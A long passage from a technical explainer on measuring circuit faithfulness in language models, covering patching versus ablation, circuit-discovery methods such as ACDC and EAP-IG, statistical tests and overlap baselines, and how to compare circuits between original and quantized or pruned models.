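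Suppose the score is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The whole model scores 3.5 on the clean prompts and −3.5 on corrupted prompts that swap the two people's roles. If the circuit scores 2.1, F is (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.8. If the corrupted prompts instead use three unrelated names, they don't favor Mary or John, so the whole model scores about 0 on them. A circuit score of 2.1 then gives an F of 0.6. A circuit that gives both names the same logit scores 0, so its F is 0.5 with the first kind of corruption and 0 with the second. A value of F therefore means little unless the report also describes the corrupted prompts.

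### Scores above 1 and below 0

F rises above 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name-mover heads. In the first example, a circuit score of 4.2 gives an F of 1.1. That is no better than an F of 0.9, because a faithful circuit should match the model's behaviour, including how strongly it favours the right answer.

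F falls below 0 when the circuit scores lower than the whole model does on the corrupted prompts. Seth and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on the IOI task. The whole model's logit difference was 1.69, but one circuit run alone scored −0.57, which gives an F of −0.35. Clipping F to the range from 0 to 1, as some software does, would turn this into 0, the score of a circuit that carries no relevant information, even though this circuit favoured the wrong name. Clipping also turns an F of 1.4 into 1, which looks like a perfect score.

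Because F is a ratio, it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, and CircuitKIT then marks it as invalid. For the same reason, F can change depending on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the whole model scores 4.0 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, the circuit scores 3.2 and 0.6, and both corrupted scores are zero. Dividing the averages gives an F of 0.90, but averaging the two ratios, 0.8 and 3.0, gives 1.9.

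Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this effect in the published IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Averaging the ratios gave a substantially higher figure, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues consider this spread a real weakness because the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think it is mostly harmless because the extreme values tend to occur where the whole model's behaviour is weak, which makes the ratio's denominator small. That explains the extreme values better than it explains a wide spread among ordinary prompts, so publishing the raw logit differences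 alongside the ratio is safest.

A circuit can also have a good average without making the mistakes the model makes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares the circuit's answers with the model's answers instead of the correct ones, separately for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. A circuit that always named the right person would do the task better than the model, but it would agree with the model on every prompt in the first group and none in the second, so it would not explain the model's errors.

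### Finding the circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit largely by hand, which is impractical for most models and tasks. Automated methods treat the model as a graph whose edges connect the output of one component to the input of a later one. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) counts 2,041 such edges in GPT-2 small and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

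ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery, starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each edge it substitutes the activation from the corrupted prompt, and it cuts the edge permanently if the metric barely changes. The edges left at the end form the circuit. This method tests every edge directly, but it needs a separate model run for each one.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which measures how quickly the metric changes as the activation changes. According to Wu and colleagues, this takes two forward runs of the model and one backward run. The estimate is reliable only for small changes. If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", a slight change to its input has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero,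 even though replacing the whole input would ruin the answer.

A refinement called EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean activations. The score for an edge from component u to component v is

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} g_k$$

where x and x′ are u's clean and corrupted activations, m is the number of points, and g is the gradient at v's input when that input is k/m of the way from corrupted to clean. The experimenter keeps the edges with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. On GPT-2 small, finding and scoring an IOI circuit took Seth and colleagues 87 seconds with EAP-IG and 3,322 seconds with ACDC.

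Edge pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every edge a gate and trains the gates while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training rewards outputs that match the whole model's and penalizes open gates, so edges that contribute little end up closed. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to individual weights as well as edges.

### Completeness, minimality and functional faithfulness

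A faithful circuit can still leave out components that the model uses. A complete circuit contains all of them. The simplest check for completeness is to disable the circuit, leave the rest of the model running and see whether the behaviour disappears. The three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small fail this check because of the backup heads. A researcher who tracks an incomplete circuit through compression would miss any damage to the omitted components.

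For a stricter check, Wang and colleagues removed the same group of heads from both the circuit and the whole model and compared the two scores. If the circuit is complete, the scores should stay close whichever heads they remove. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible groups, so they could test only a sample.

Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Testing it fully requires trying every subset, which is feasible only for very small circuits. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and one with 400 edges has far too many to test. Senthil Kumar trained models further to concentrate a behaviour in few edges, then ran the full test on 19 small circuits from these models and found that 11 were exactly minimal. Circuits in ordinary models are probably less likely to be minimal. Testing edges in pairs also revealed dependencies that removing one edge at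 a time had missed.

Yu and colleagues define functional faithfulness as a circuit's accuracy on the task after everything outside the circuit has been deleted. Earlier circuits, including the one for IOI, often gave nearly random answers under this test. They were also incomplete, because the rest of the model still performed adequately without them. Yu and colleagues argue that patching is too lenient because activations from a corrupted prompt still contain much of the information in the clean prompt.

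However, deletion may make a circuit fail even if the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. A deleted component outputs only zeros, which never happens in normal use, so later components receive inputs unlike any in training. For this reason, Senthil Kumar replaces activations with corrupted ones.

### Patching and ablation

The dispute is partly about what the circuit has to explain. Patching keeps whatever the clean and corrupted prompts share, so on IOI it tests only whether the circuit picks the right name. Setting the components outside the circuit to zero removes that shared information, so the circuit must also predict that a name comes next. Replacing those components with their average outputs falls between the two, since an average keeps whatever the prompts have in common.

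Miller and colleagues show how the circuit depends on the ablation method, using a Tracr model, a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The model reads a string of letters and calculates the proportion so far that are x. One edge carries only the position of each letter, which is the same in the clean and corrupted strings. Patching this edge has no effect, but setting it to zero destroys the position information, so the edge belongs only in the circuit defined by zero ablation. Earlier researchers had used that circuit to judge three automated methods that rely on patching, and the methods appeared to make errors. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the patching circuit, after adjusting two of them to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

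The two measures also give very different results in ordinary language models. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI and the greater-than task in six models, then scored each circuit with both measures, using zero ablation.

| Model | IOI, patching | IOI, ablation | Greater-than, patching | Greater-than, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
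| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

All twelve circuits appear almost perfectly faithful when measured by patching. When measured by ablation, the IOI circuits range from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2. Gemma-2-2B's greater-than circuit scores 0.86, so the low score is not a general property of that model.

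A circuit for refusing harmful requests shows a larger gap. Seth and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct harmful requests as clean prompts and harmless ones as corrupted prompts, and scored the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". The circuit scored 0.85 under patching, so it accounted for most of the difference between the model's outputs on the two kinds of request. It scored −2.61 with everything else set to zero, which means that the isolated circuit favoured "Yes" more strongly on harmful requests than the whole model did on harmless ones. The components that distinguish harmful requests were evidently not enough to produce a refusal without the rest of the model.

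CircuitKIT's own developers produced these results, and most of the runs use a single random seed. Each circuit keeps about 70% of the model's components, which makes a high patching score easier to get. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the circuit's patching faithfulness was 1.00, but its score was only 1.2 times that of a randomly chosen part of the model of the same size. A high patching score also did not identify the circuits that worked best as guides for pruning.

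### How the method changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices an experimenter makes in a faithfulness test: what replacement value to use, how finely to divide the model, whether to replace whole components or single edges, whether to replace them at every token position, whether to break a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same choices.

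They then varied some of these choices for the published IOI circuit. Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Scores were lower when they used activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages, and when they replaced activations at every token position instead of only where a component is inactive according to the circuit. The circuit also scored better when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The variant that best matched Wang and colleagues' description, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. If Wang and colleagues had used that variant, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges.

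The choice of replacement values can change what counts as a chance result. In one task, Pythia-2.8B names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. When they used activations from a corrupted prompt, accuracy was 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer.

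CircuitKIT's results show that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a variant of EAP-IG called EAP-GP scores 1.00 by patching and 0.22 by ablation. IBCircuit, which learns a gate for each component, scores 0.49 and 0.71, so it ranks below EAP-GP by patching and above it by ablation. Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that rankings can reverse, but Miller and colleagues' experiments show large changes in the scores of given circuits, not a reversal in ranking.

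Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. They advise matching the method to the claim, so a circuit made of edges should be tested by replacing edges. Otherwise, they see no single correct method. Faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if the experimenters made the same choices, and anyone comparing two models has to fix those choices in advance.

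### Statistical tests of a circuit

No particular value of F separates a faithful circuit from an unfaithful one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced that judgement with statistical tests of three properties that an ideal circuit would have:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the whole model should each have about an even chance of getting the higher score. They allowed the chance to lie anywhere from 40% to 60%.
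- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the scores of the remaining model should have no statistical relation to the whole model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To learn what removing an irrelevant edge does, they added random paths to the circuit and then cut edges from those paths.

Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six circuits. The two from Tracr models passed all three, as expected. In small research models, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or about half of the greater-than circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

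A circuit that scores slightly below the model on nearly every prompt fails the equivalence test, even with an F of 0.95. Because this standard is so strict, Shi and colleagues also ran a milder test that compares a circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. They are useful approximations, though some of their edges do nothing and some of the relevant computation happens outside them.

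For IOI and greater-than, replacing the whole model's activations with corrupted ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's, which casts doubt on a common completeness check. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by, especially when the removal uses patching. A circuit passes their equivalence or independence test when the test finds no evidence against that property, but they did not measure how often the tests would miss a real failure.

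### Error bars

Using a different sample of prompts can change a circuit's faithfulness score, and it can also lead the search to a different circuit. To estimate the first effect, the experimenter uses bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test prompts with replacement and recalculating F for each one. The range of the middle 95% of these values serves as an error bar. Estimating the second effect takes longer because the experimenter has to rerun the whole search on every sample.

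Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on 100 such samples, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They argue that an edge's importance is an average over prompts, so researchers should report its uncertainty. In GPT-2 small they measured the effect of every edge on each IOI prompt exactly, and the effects still varied widely between prompts. EAP's approximation adds further noise. Choosing which edges to keep can then turn small differences in scores into large differences between circuits.

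Circuit overlap, the number of shared components divided by the number found in either circuit, measures how much the search results vary. When Seth and colleagues repeated their search on three samples for each model and task, the average overlap was between 0.80 and 0.92. Larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 70% of a model's components have an expected overlap of about 0.54, compared with about 0.03 for selections of 5%. Reports of circuit overlap should therefore include the overlap expected by chance for circuits of that size.

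Some of the variation comes from the search method, and better methods can reduce it. EAP-IG weights the gradients at all points between the corrupted and clean inputs equally, even if the activation changes much more over some steps than others. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. Across several models and tasks, their circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

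Results also vary with the wording of the prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Drawing new prompts from the same templates cannot reveal this variation, so error bars calculated that way apply only to those templates.

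### Controls

A circuit should perform better than random circuits of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. However, a random set of edges may contain no complete path from the input to the output, which would make it very easy to beat. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by building their random circuits from complete paths.

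The search method needs a similar control, and Senthil Kumar provided one by also ranking the edges in random order. Across 32 combinations of task and model, the random ranking had to keep about 13 times as many edges as EAP-IG to reach comparable accuracy. EAP-IG therefore found edges that mattered to the task, and its circuits did not succeed merely because most of the models' edges were unnecessary.

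The final score should come from prompts that were not used to find the circuit, or it will partly reflect quirks of the prompts used in the search. Senthil Kumar used 2,000 prompts to find each circuit, another 2,000 to choose its size, and 1,000 held out for the final test. On the held-out prompts, 91 of the 96 final circuits were within 5 percentage points of the full graph's accuracy, and the other five exceeded that limit by a median of 0.9 points. Given Wu and colleagues' result, some of the held-out prompts should also use new templates.

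## Comparing a circuit in the original and the compressed model

A faithfulness test measures how well a set of components accounts for one model's behaviour. To compare two models, the experimenter also has to decide which circuit to test, which model's score to measure it against, and how to pair components if the compressed model has fewer of them. The four ways to make the comparison are to carry the original's circuit over to the compressed model, search for a new circuit there, copy activations from one model into the other, or match components by what they do. Many of the worked examples involve fine-tuned models or models of different sizes, but the procedures also apply to compressed models.

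### Carrying the circuit over

The simplest comparison is to find the circuit in the original model and run the same faithfulness test on its components in the compressed model. The replacement activations should come from the compressed model's own runs on the corrupted prompts, since activations from the original would mix the two models. A high faithfulness score supports the claim that the components that were enough for the task before compression still are. The test requires every component to keep its position in the model, as it does under quantization and under pruning that only sets individual weights to zero.

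Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, ran this test on Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, and the model had to name what was in one of them, so guessing among the seven objects would give 0.14 accuracy. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, leaving the MLP layers running and replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages.

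| Model | Whole model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Circuit ÷ its own model | Circuit ÷ Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B (trained on conversations) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Goat-7B (trained on arithmetic) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| FLoat-7B (trained on arithmetic) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

Prakash and colleagues define faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by its own model's accuracy, without subtracting a corrupted baseline. Random circuits with the same number of heads at each token position had an accuracy of at most 0.01, so the circuit's 72 heads matter in all four models. In Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, the circuit's accuracy is about 10 points below the whole model's, which means other heads also contribute, though this test can't identify them.

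A circuit can also remain faithful while the functions of its components change, so Prakash and colleagues tested what the heads do. For example, one prompt might place a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z and ask about Box X. Another might place a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C and ask about Box C. The experimenter copies the outputs of a group of heads from the run about Box C into the run about Box X. If those heads carry the object itself, the answer should become "computer". If they carry the object's position in the list, it should become "cross", the third object in the prompt about Box X.

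In Llama-7B, one group of heads fetched the object and two groups carried its position. The test did not identify the role of the remaining group. The same heads had the same roles in all three fine-tuned models, but fetched the object more accurately. Passing a role test like this one is better evidence that a compressed model kept the mechanism than a faithfulness score alone.

### Which model to measure against

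Suppose the average logit difference on the clean prompts is 3.0 for the original model and 0.6 for the compressed model, and both models score zero on the corrupted prompts. The old circuit, run alone in the compressed model, scores 0.57. Its faithfulness is 0.57/0.6 = 0.95 measured against the compressed model, but 0.57/3.0 = 0.19 measured against the original.

The 0.95 means that the old components still produce nearly all of the compressed model's preference for the right answer, but the 0.19 means that this preference is less than a fifth as strong as it was in the original. A logit difference of 3.0 makes the right answer about 20 times as probable as the wrong one, while 0.6 makes it only 1.8 times as probable. Reporting only the 0.95 would make a badly weakened capability look intact.

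The 0.19 is also ambiguous by itself. Suppose the compressed model still scored 3.0 but the old circuit scored 0.57. Faithfulness against the original would again be 0.19, but the behaviour would be intact, with other components producing most of it. Faithfulness against the compressed model is 0.95 in the earlier case and 0.19 in this one, so a report has to include both scores to distinguish them.

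When the corrupted baselines are zero, the two scores have a simple relation:

$$F_{\text{against original}} = F_{\text{against compressed}} \times \frac{\text{compressed model's score}}{\text{original model's score}}$$

In the example where the compressed model scores 0.6, this is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Real baselines are often far from zero, and compression can change them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small's average corrupted score is 0.03 on one version of the IOI task but −6.72 on a task about capital cities. The report should therefore list both models' clean and corrupted scores alongside the circuit's score. If compression has destroyed the capability, the compressed model's clean and corrupted scores will be almost equal, and faithfulness measured against that model will be meaningless.

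The table of fine-tuned models shows the same effect in the other direction. Goat-7B's circuit reaches 0.89 of the full model's accuracy but 1.11 of Llama-7B's, because fine-tuning improved the behaviour.

### Searching for the circuit afresh

If the original circuit is no longer sufficient in the compressed model, testing it there cannot show which components now perform the computation. The experimenter therefore repeats the search in the compressed model with the same method, prompts and settings, then compares the two circuits. One measure is the circuit overlap. Another is the rank correlation between the two sets of importance scores, which is 1 if both models rank the components in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The rank correlation doesn't depend on the cutoff the experimenter chooses for including components in the circuit. *Mechanistically Interpreting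 Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures separately for the 25 most and the 25 least important components.

Close agreement supports the claim that the same components matter most in both models, but it does not show that they still do the task well. Low overlap is also hard to interpret if the circuits differ in size. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits from scratch in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained almost all of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit. Even if all 72 were included, the overlap would be only 72/175 = 0.41. It therefore helps to also report the share of the old circuit that reappears, which is close to 1 here.

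Giving both circuits the same number of edges avoids the problem of size. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did this for two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair writes from left to right, and the other is a version retrained to fill in masked words. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model and calculated error bars by resampling the prompts. They also calculated each circuit's centre of gravity across the layers:

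$$\text{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

where A is the total importance of the components in layer l. For IOI in one pair, the edge overlap was 0.19 and the centre of gravity moved from layer 17.5 to 20.4. For Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the overlap was 0.008 and the centre moved from layer 16.5 to 4.8. The centre of gravity gives the low Countdown overlap a more definite meaning, since the important computation had moved much earlier in the network. Kong and colleagues treat the 1,000 edges as a summary of the most important connections and do not claim that they form complete circuits.

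They searched only on prompts that both models answered correctly. This prevents the comparison from mistaking a failure for a different method, but it means the results describe only successful answers. About 20% of the Countdown prompts qualified. In a compression test, the same rule would exclude every prompt that the model could no longer answer correctly after compression, so the tester should report how many prompts qualified and analyse the newly failed ones separately.

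### What counts as high overlap

A short calculation gives the overlap to expect by chance. If each circuit is a random selection of a proportion p of the components, they share about p² of all components, and together they cover about 2p − p². The expected overlap is approximately

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

This gives the figure of 0.54 for circuits that keep 70% of the components. The overlap of two such circuits is at least 0.40, even if they are chosen to differ as much as possible.

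When Seth and colleagues repeated the search in an unchanged model, they got overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 for circuits of that size, which shows how much overlap to expect without compression. An overlap of 0.85 between an original and its compressed copy would therefore not indicate a change. An overlap of 0.70 would be roughly halfway between the level expected by chance and the level found in an unchanged model. These baselines apply only to that circuit size and search method, so a team would need to measure its own by repeating the search on several prompt samples in both models.

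Hanna and colleagues give an exact test against chance. If a model has N components and the two circuits contain n and K of them, the probability that random circuits share exactly k components is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Summing this over the observed k and all larger values gives the probability of an overlap at least that large. Two sets of 26 heads chosen at random from GPT-2 small's 144 share 4.7 heads on average, an overlap of about 0.10.

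Beating chance is a low standard, because some components matter for almost any task. Hanna and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small for nine tasks, and every pair had a node overlap (shared attention heads and MLP layers) of at least about 0.25. Edge overlap was much lower, often between 0.05 and 0.15. Two circuits for unrelated tasks in the original model are therefore a more demanding baseline than two random circuits, and node and edge overlap need separate baselines.

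### High overlap with low faithfulness

Even very high overlap does not guarantee that a circuit works. Hanna and colleagues used EAP, the fast gradient-based search, to build circuits in GPT-2 small. The smallest one containing at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit had 0% faithfulness. The corresponding circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%.

One missing edge can make a circuit much less faithful, even if the circuit overlaps well with a reference circuit. On subject-verb agreement, an EAP circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the reference circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think this is probably because the EAP circuit lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. The circuit can hardly work without that edge, but overlap counts all edges equally. They suggest weighting each edge by its importance,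 which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

Overlap also gives a single score for each pair of circuits, even when one circuit is more faithful on the other's task than the reverse. The circuits for naming a capital city's country and an object's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-city task, but the capital-city circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains why it worked better on other tasks.

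Across all pairs of tasks, overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86 for nodes). Hanna and colleagues point out that much of this correlation comes from the easy cases, since circuits with almost no overlap fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. At moderate overlaps, where a tester most needs help, overlap did not predict faithfulness. They compared tasks within one model, but an experimenter can also swap circuits between models, running the old circuit in the compressed model and the new circuit in the original, and report all the scores next to the overlap.

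Low overlap can also mislead. Seth and colleagues tested CD-T, too, a search method that traces how much each component contributes without using gradients. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its circuit scored 0.89 for faithfulness by patching and 1.00 by ablation. But 12 of its 15 highest-ranked components were MLP layers, and the other three were heads outside the reference set of IOI heads. Two faithful circuits from the same unchanged model can therefore have different leading components. If a team used EAP-IG on the original model and CD-T on the compressed one, it might blame compression for a difference that came from the search method.

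### Copying activations between models

Neither faithfulness nor overlap shows which step of a circuit was damaged by compression. Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to answer this kind of question. The experimenter runs the original model on a prompt, saves the output of one component or group of components, and inserts it at the same place while the compressed model processes the same prompt. Ordinary patching instead uses one model and two prompts.

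The result is the share of the lost score that the patch restores. With the earlier scores of 3.0 for the original and 0.6 for the compressed model, a patch that raises the compressed model to 2.4 restores (2.4 − 0.6)/(3.0 − 0.6) = 75% of the lost score. This is evidence that the compressed model can still use the right information when given it, and that the damage lies in or before the patched components. The experimenter can also insert the compressed model's activations into the original to measure how much harm they cause when everything else is intact.

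Prakash and colleagues used the method to explain why fine-tuning on arithmetic had improved performance on the box task. They inserted head outputs from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that carry the position to the end of the prompt also raised accuracy considerably.

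Some of the improvement may have happened before the object-fetching heads, because their output already contains nearly everything the model needs to answer, including the results of any improvements in earlier heads. In a compressed model, patching a late component can likewise restore the answer even if the error began much earlier. To check for this, an experimenter can put the original weights back into the late head while still feeding it the compressed model's activations. If performance stays low, the problem is probably in the head's inputs.

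The method requires the two models to have components of the same shape and compatible representations. Prakash and colleagues note that fine-tuning could have changed the representations enough to prevent the patches from working, although it did not. Quantization and pruning without retraining start from the original model's weights, so the representations are probably compatible, but retraining makes this less certain. If a patch fails, the component may not have been the problem, or the compressed model may have been unable to use the inserted activations. Patching components outside the circuit provides a control, since it should restore little.

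### When components have no counterpart

If compression removes whole heads or layers, the experimenter has to match components by function. One approach, which researchers have used for DistilGPT-2, is to record where each head attends and how removing it changes the output, then pair it with the most similar head in the other model. The experimenter can then test the matched components for faithfulness as a circuit. If they pass, the result supports the claim that components with similar functions carry out the task in both models.

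Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, learn the matching automatically. They start with an importance score for every head and MLP layer in a source model, and multiply these scores by a matrix to predict the scores in a target model. A function then turns each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1, which sets how much of that target component's clean activation to restore:

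$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j) A_j^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Training adjusts the matrix until the target model's output is close to its normal output on the clean prompt, while a penalty on the average m keeps the circuit small. Both models' weights stay fixed. To test whether the matching generalizes, Shao and colleagues train the matrix on five tasks and use it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

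Each predicted circuit gets a score for its faithfulness across a range of sizes, on which a random matching gets 0.25. Circuits predicted for unseen tasks in the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model from the 1-billion-parameter one averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model. Matching layers by relative depth scored 0.25 on every task, no better than random. A tester therefore can't assume that a component halfway through one model corresponds to one halfway through the other.

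Transfer was much weaker for other pairs. On a multiple-choice task, Shao and colleagues report that the best transferred circuit recovered 103% of the direct circuit's score for that Llama pair, and 28% from the 0.5- to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model. These percentages are not corrected for the random baseline. In the Qwen pair, the transferred circuit scored 0.30 and the direct one 1.07, so a random matching, at 0.25, would count as 23% recovery. The 103% is also less impressive than it looks, because the direct circuit scored only 0.47.

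A learned matching also may not show that a mechanism survived. Training rewards circuits that work in the target model, so the matrix might find one without relying on the source circuit. To check for this, Shao and colleagues shuffled the source scores after training. On the multiple-choice task the result fell from 0.48 to 0.27, so the source circuit clearly mattered. On an easy science quiz it fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, which suggests that much of what the matrix learned came from the target model alone. A compression test would need the same control.

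The main experiments transferred circuits from smaller models to larger ones. Checking a compressed model usually requires transfer from larger to smaller, which Shao and colleagues report is often easier. They did not test whether a circuit had survived compression, so the method is a promising way to propose matches, but the faithfulness test is still needed to confirm them.

### Checking that the analysed model is the deployed one

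All these comparisons assume that the experimenter analyses the same compressed model that people will use. That can be difficult because interpretability software may not support the deployed model's format or arithmetic. Elluru and colleagues, for instance, wanted to use AWQ, a common 4-bit method, but its official software did not support two of their model families, so they used a simpler 4-bit method. In their main experiments, they also compressed only the parts that process the image and pass it to the language model, not the language model itself. Their results might not hold for a model compressed throughout with AWQ.

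Low-precision arithmetic can affect the circuit search as well as the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, rounded all of GPT-2's weights and activations to 8 bits and ran ACDC, a search that tests one edge at a time, on the IOI task. ACDC became much worse at identifying the edges of the known circuit. They explain that replacing one edge may change the output by less than the smallest step the format can store, so the effect is rounded to zero, and that a small activation can disappear when the model adds it to a much larger one. A low-precision search might therefore miss some effects and find a different circuit, even if the model's mechanism has barely changed.

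Their solution is to keep the attention head under test at 32 bits and run the other heads at 8 bits. This made the search far more accurate than full 8-bit rounding and cut its running time by about 80% compared with ordinary ACDC. But the 32-bit head changes as the search proceeds, so the search tests a series of slightly different models, none of which anyone would deploy. The method is reasonable for finding the original model's circuit quickly, but it does not verify a particular compressed model.

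A practical compromise is to load the deployed model's rounded weights into software that calculates at higher precision. This preserves the errors in the weights but removes those from low-precision activations and sums. The experimenter should run both this version and the deployed one on every test prompt and compare their answers and logit differences. If the two versions disagree noticeably, the circuit results apply only to the version analysed. The final behavioural test should use the deployed file and the software and hardware that will run it.

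### Reading the results together

The behavioural test and the test of the carried-over circuit together give four possible outcomes. In the table, "kept" means the loss is within the margin the team set in advance. "Faithful" means the old circuit's score, measured against the compressed model, is close to its score in the original, allowing for error bars.

| Behaviour | Old circuit in the compressed model | What the result allows | Next test |
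|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Faithful | The old components are still enough on these prompts. Their individual roles may have changed, and other components may also contribute. | Test the roles of the components, then repeat both tests on new templates. |
| Kept | Not faithful | Other components may now do part of the work, or the result may depend on the ablation method. | Repeat with another ablation method, search for the circuit afresh, and run each circuit in both models. |
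| Lost | Faithful | The old components still produce what remains of the behaviour, but less strongly or less reliably. | Insert the original's activations group by group to locate the damage. |
| Lost | Not faithful | The old circuit no longer accounts for the behaviour, or too little behaviour remains to measure. | Compare the clean and corrupted scores. If they differ clearly, search afresh. Otherwise, insert the original's activations. |

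## What has been found in quantized and pruned models

### Circuit overlap in vision-language models

Elluru and colleagues compared circuits before and after compression in BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, two vision-language models that answer written questions about images. Each model has a vision encoder, a language model, and a bridge that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The researchers compressed only the encoder and the bridge, making one version of each model by rounding weights to 4 bits and another by removing half of the weights with Wanda. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products.

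Each pair consisted of a clean and a corrupted image with the same question about an object's colour or size but different answers. The 672 pairs included only questions that the original models answered correctly. Elluru and colleagues patched one component at a time to measure how much it contributed to the right answer, then compared the 25 most important and 25 least important components across the models. The table's last column gives accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images. The original BLIP-VQA scored 47.5% on it and the original LLaVA scored 54.1%.

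| Model | Compression | Overlap, top 25 | Rank correlation, top 25 | Overlap, bottom 25 | Rank correlation, bottom 25 | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | 4-bit | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 45.2% |
| BLIP-VQA | Wanda, 50% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 40.8% |
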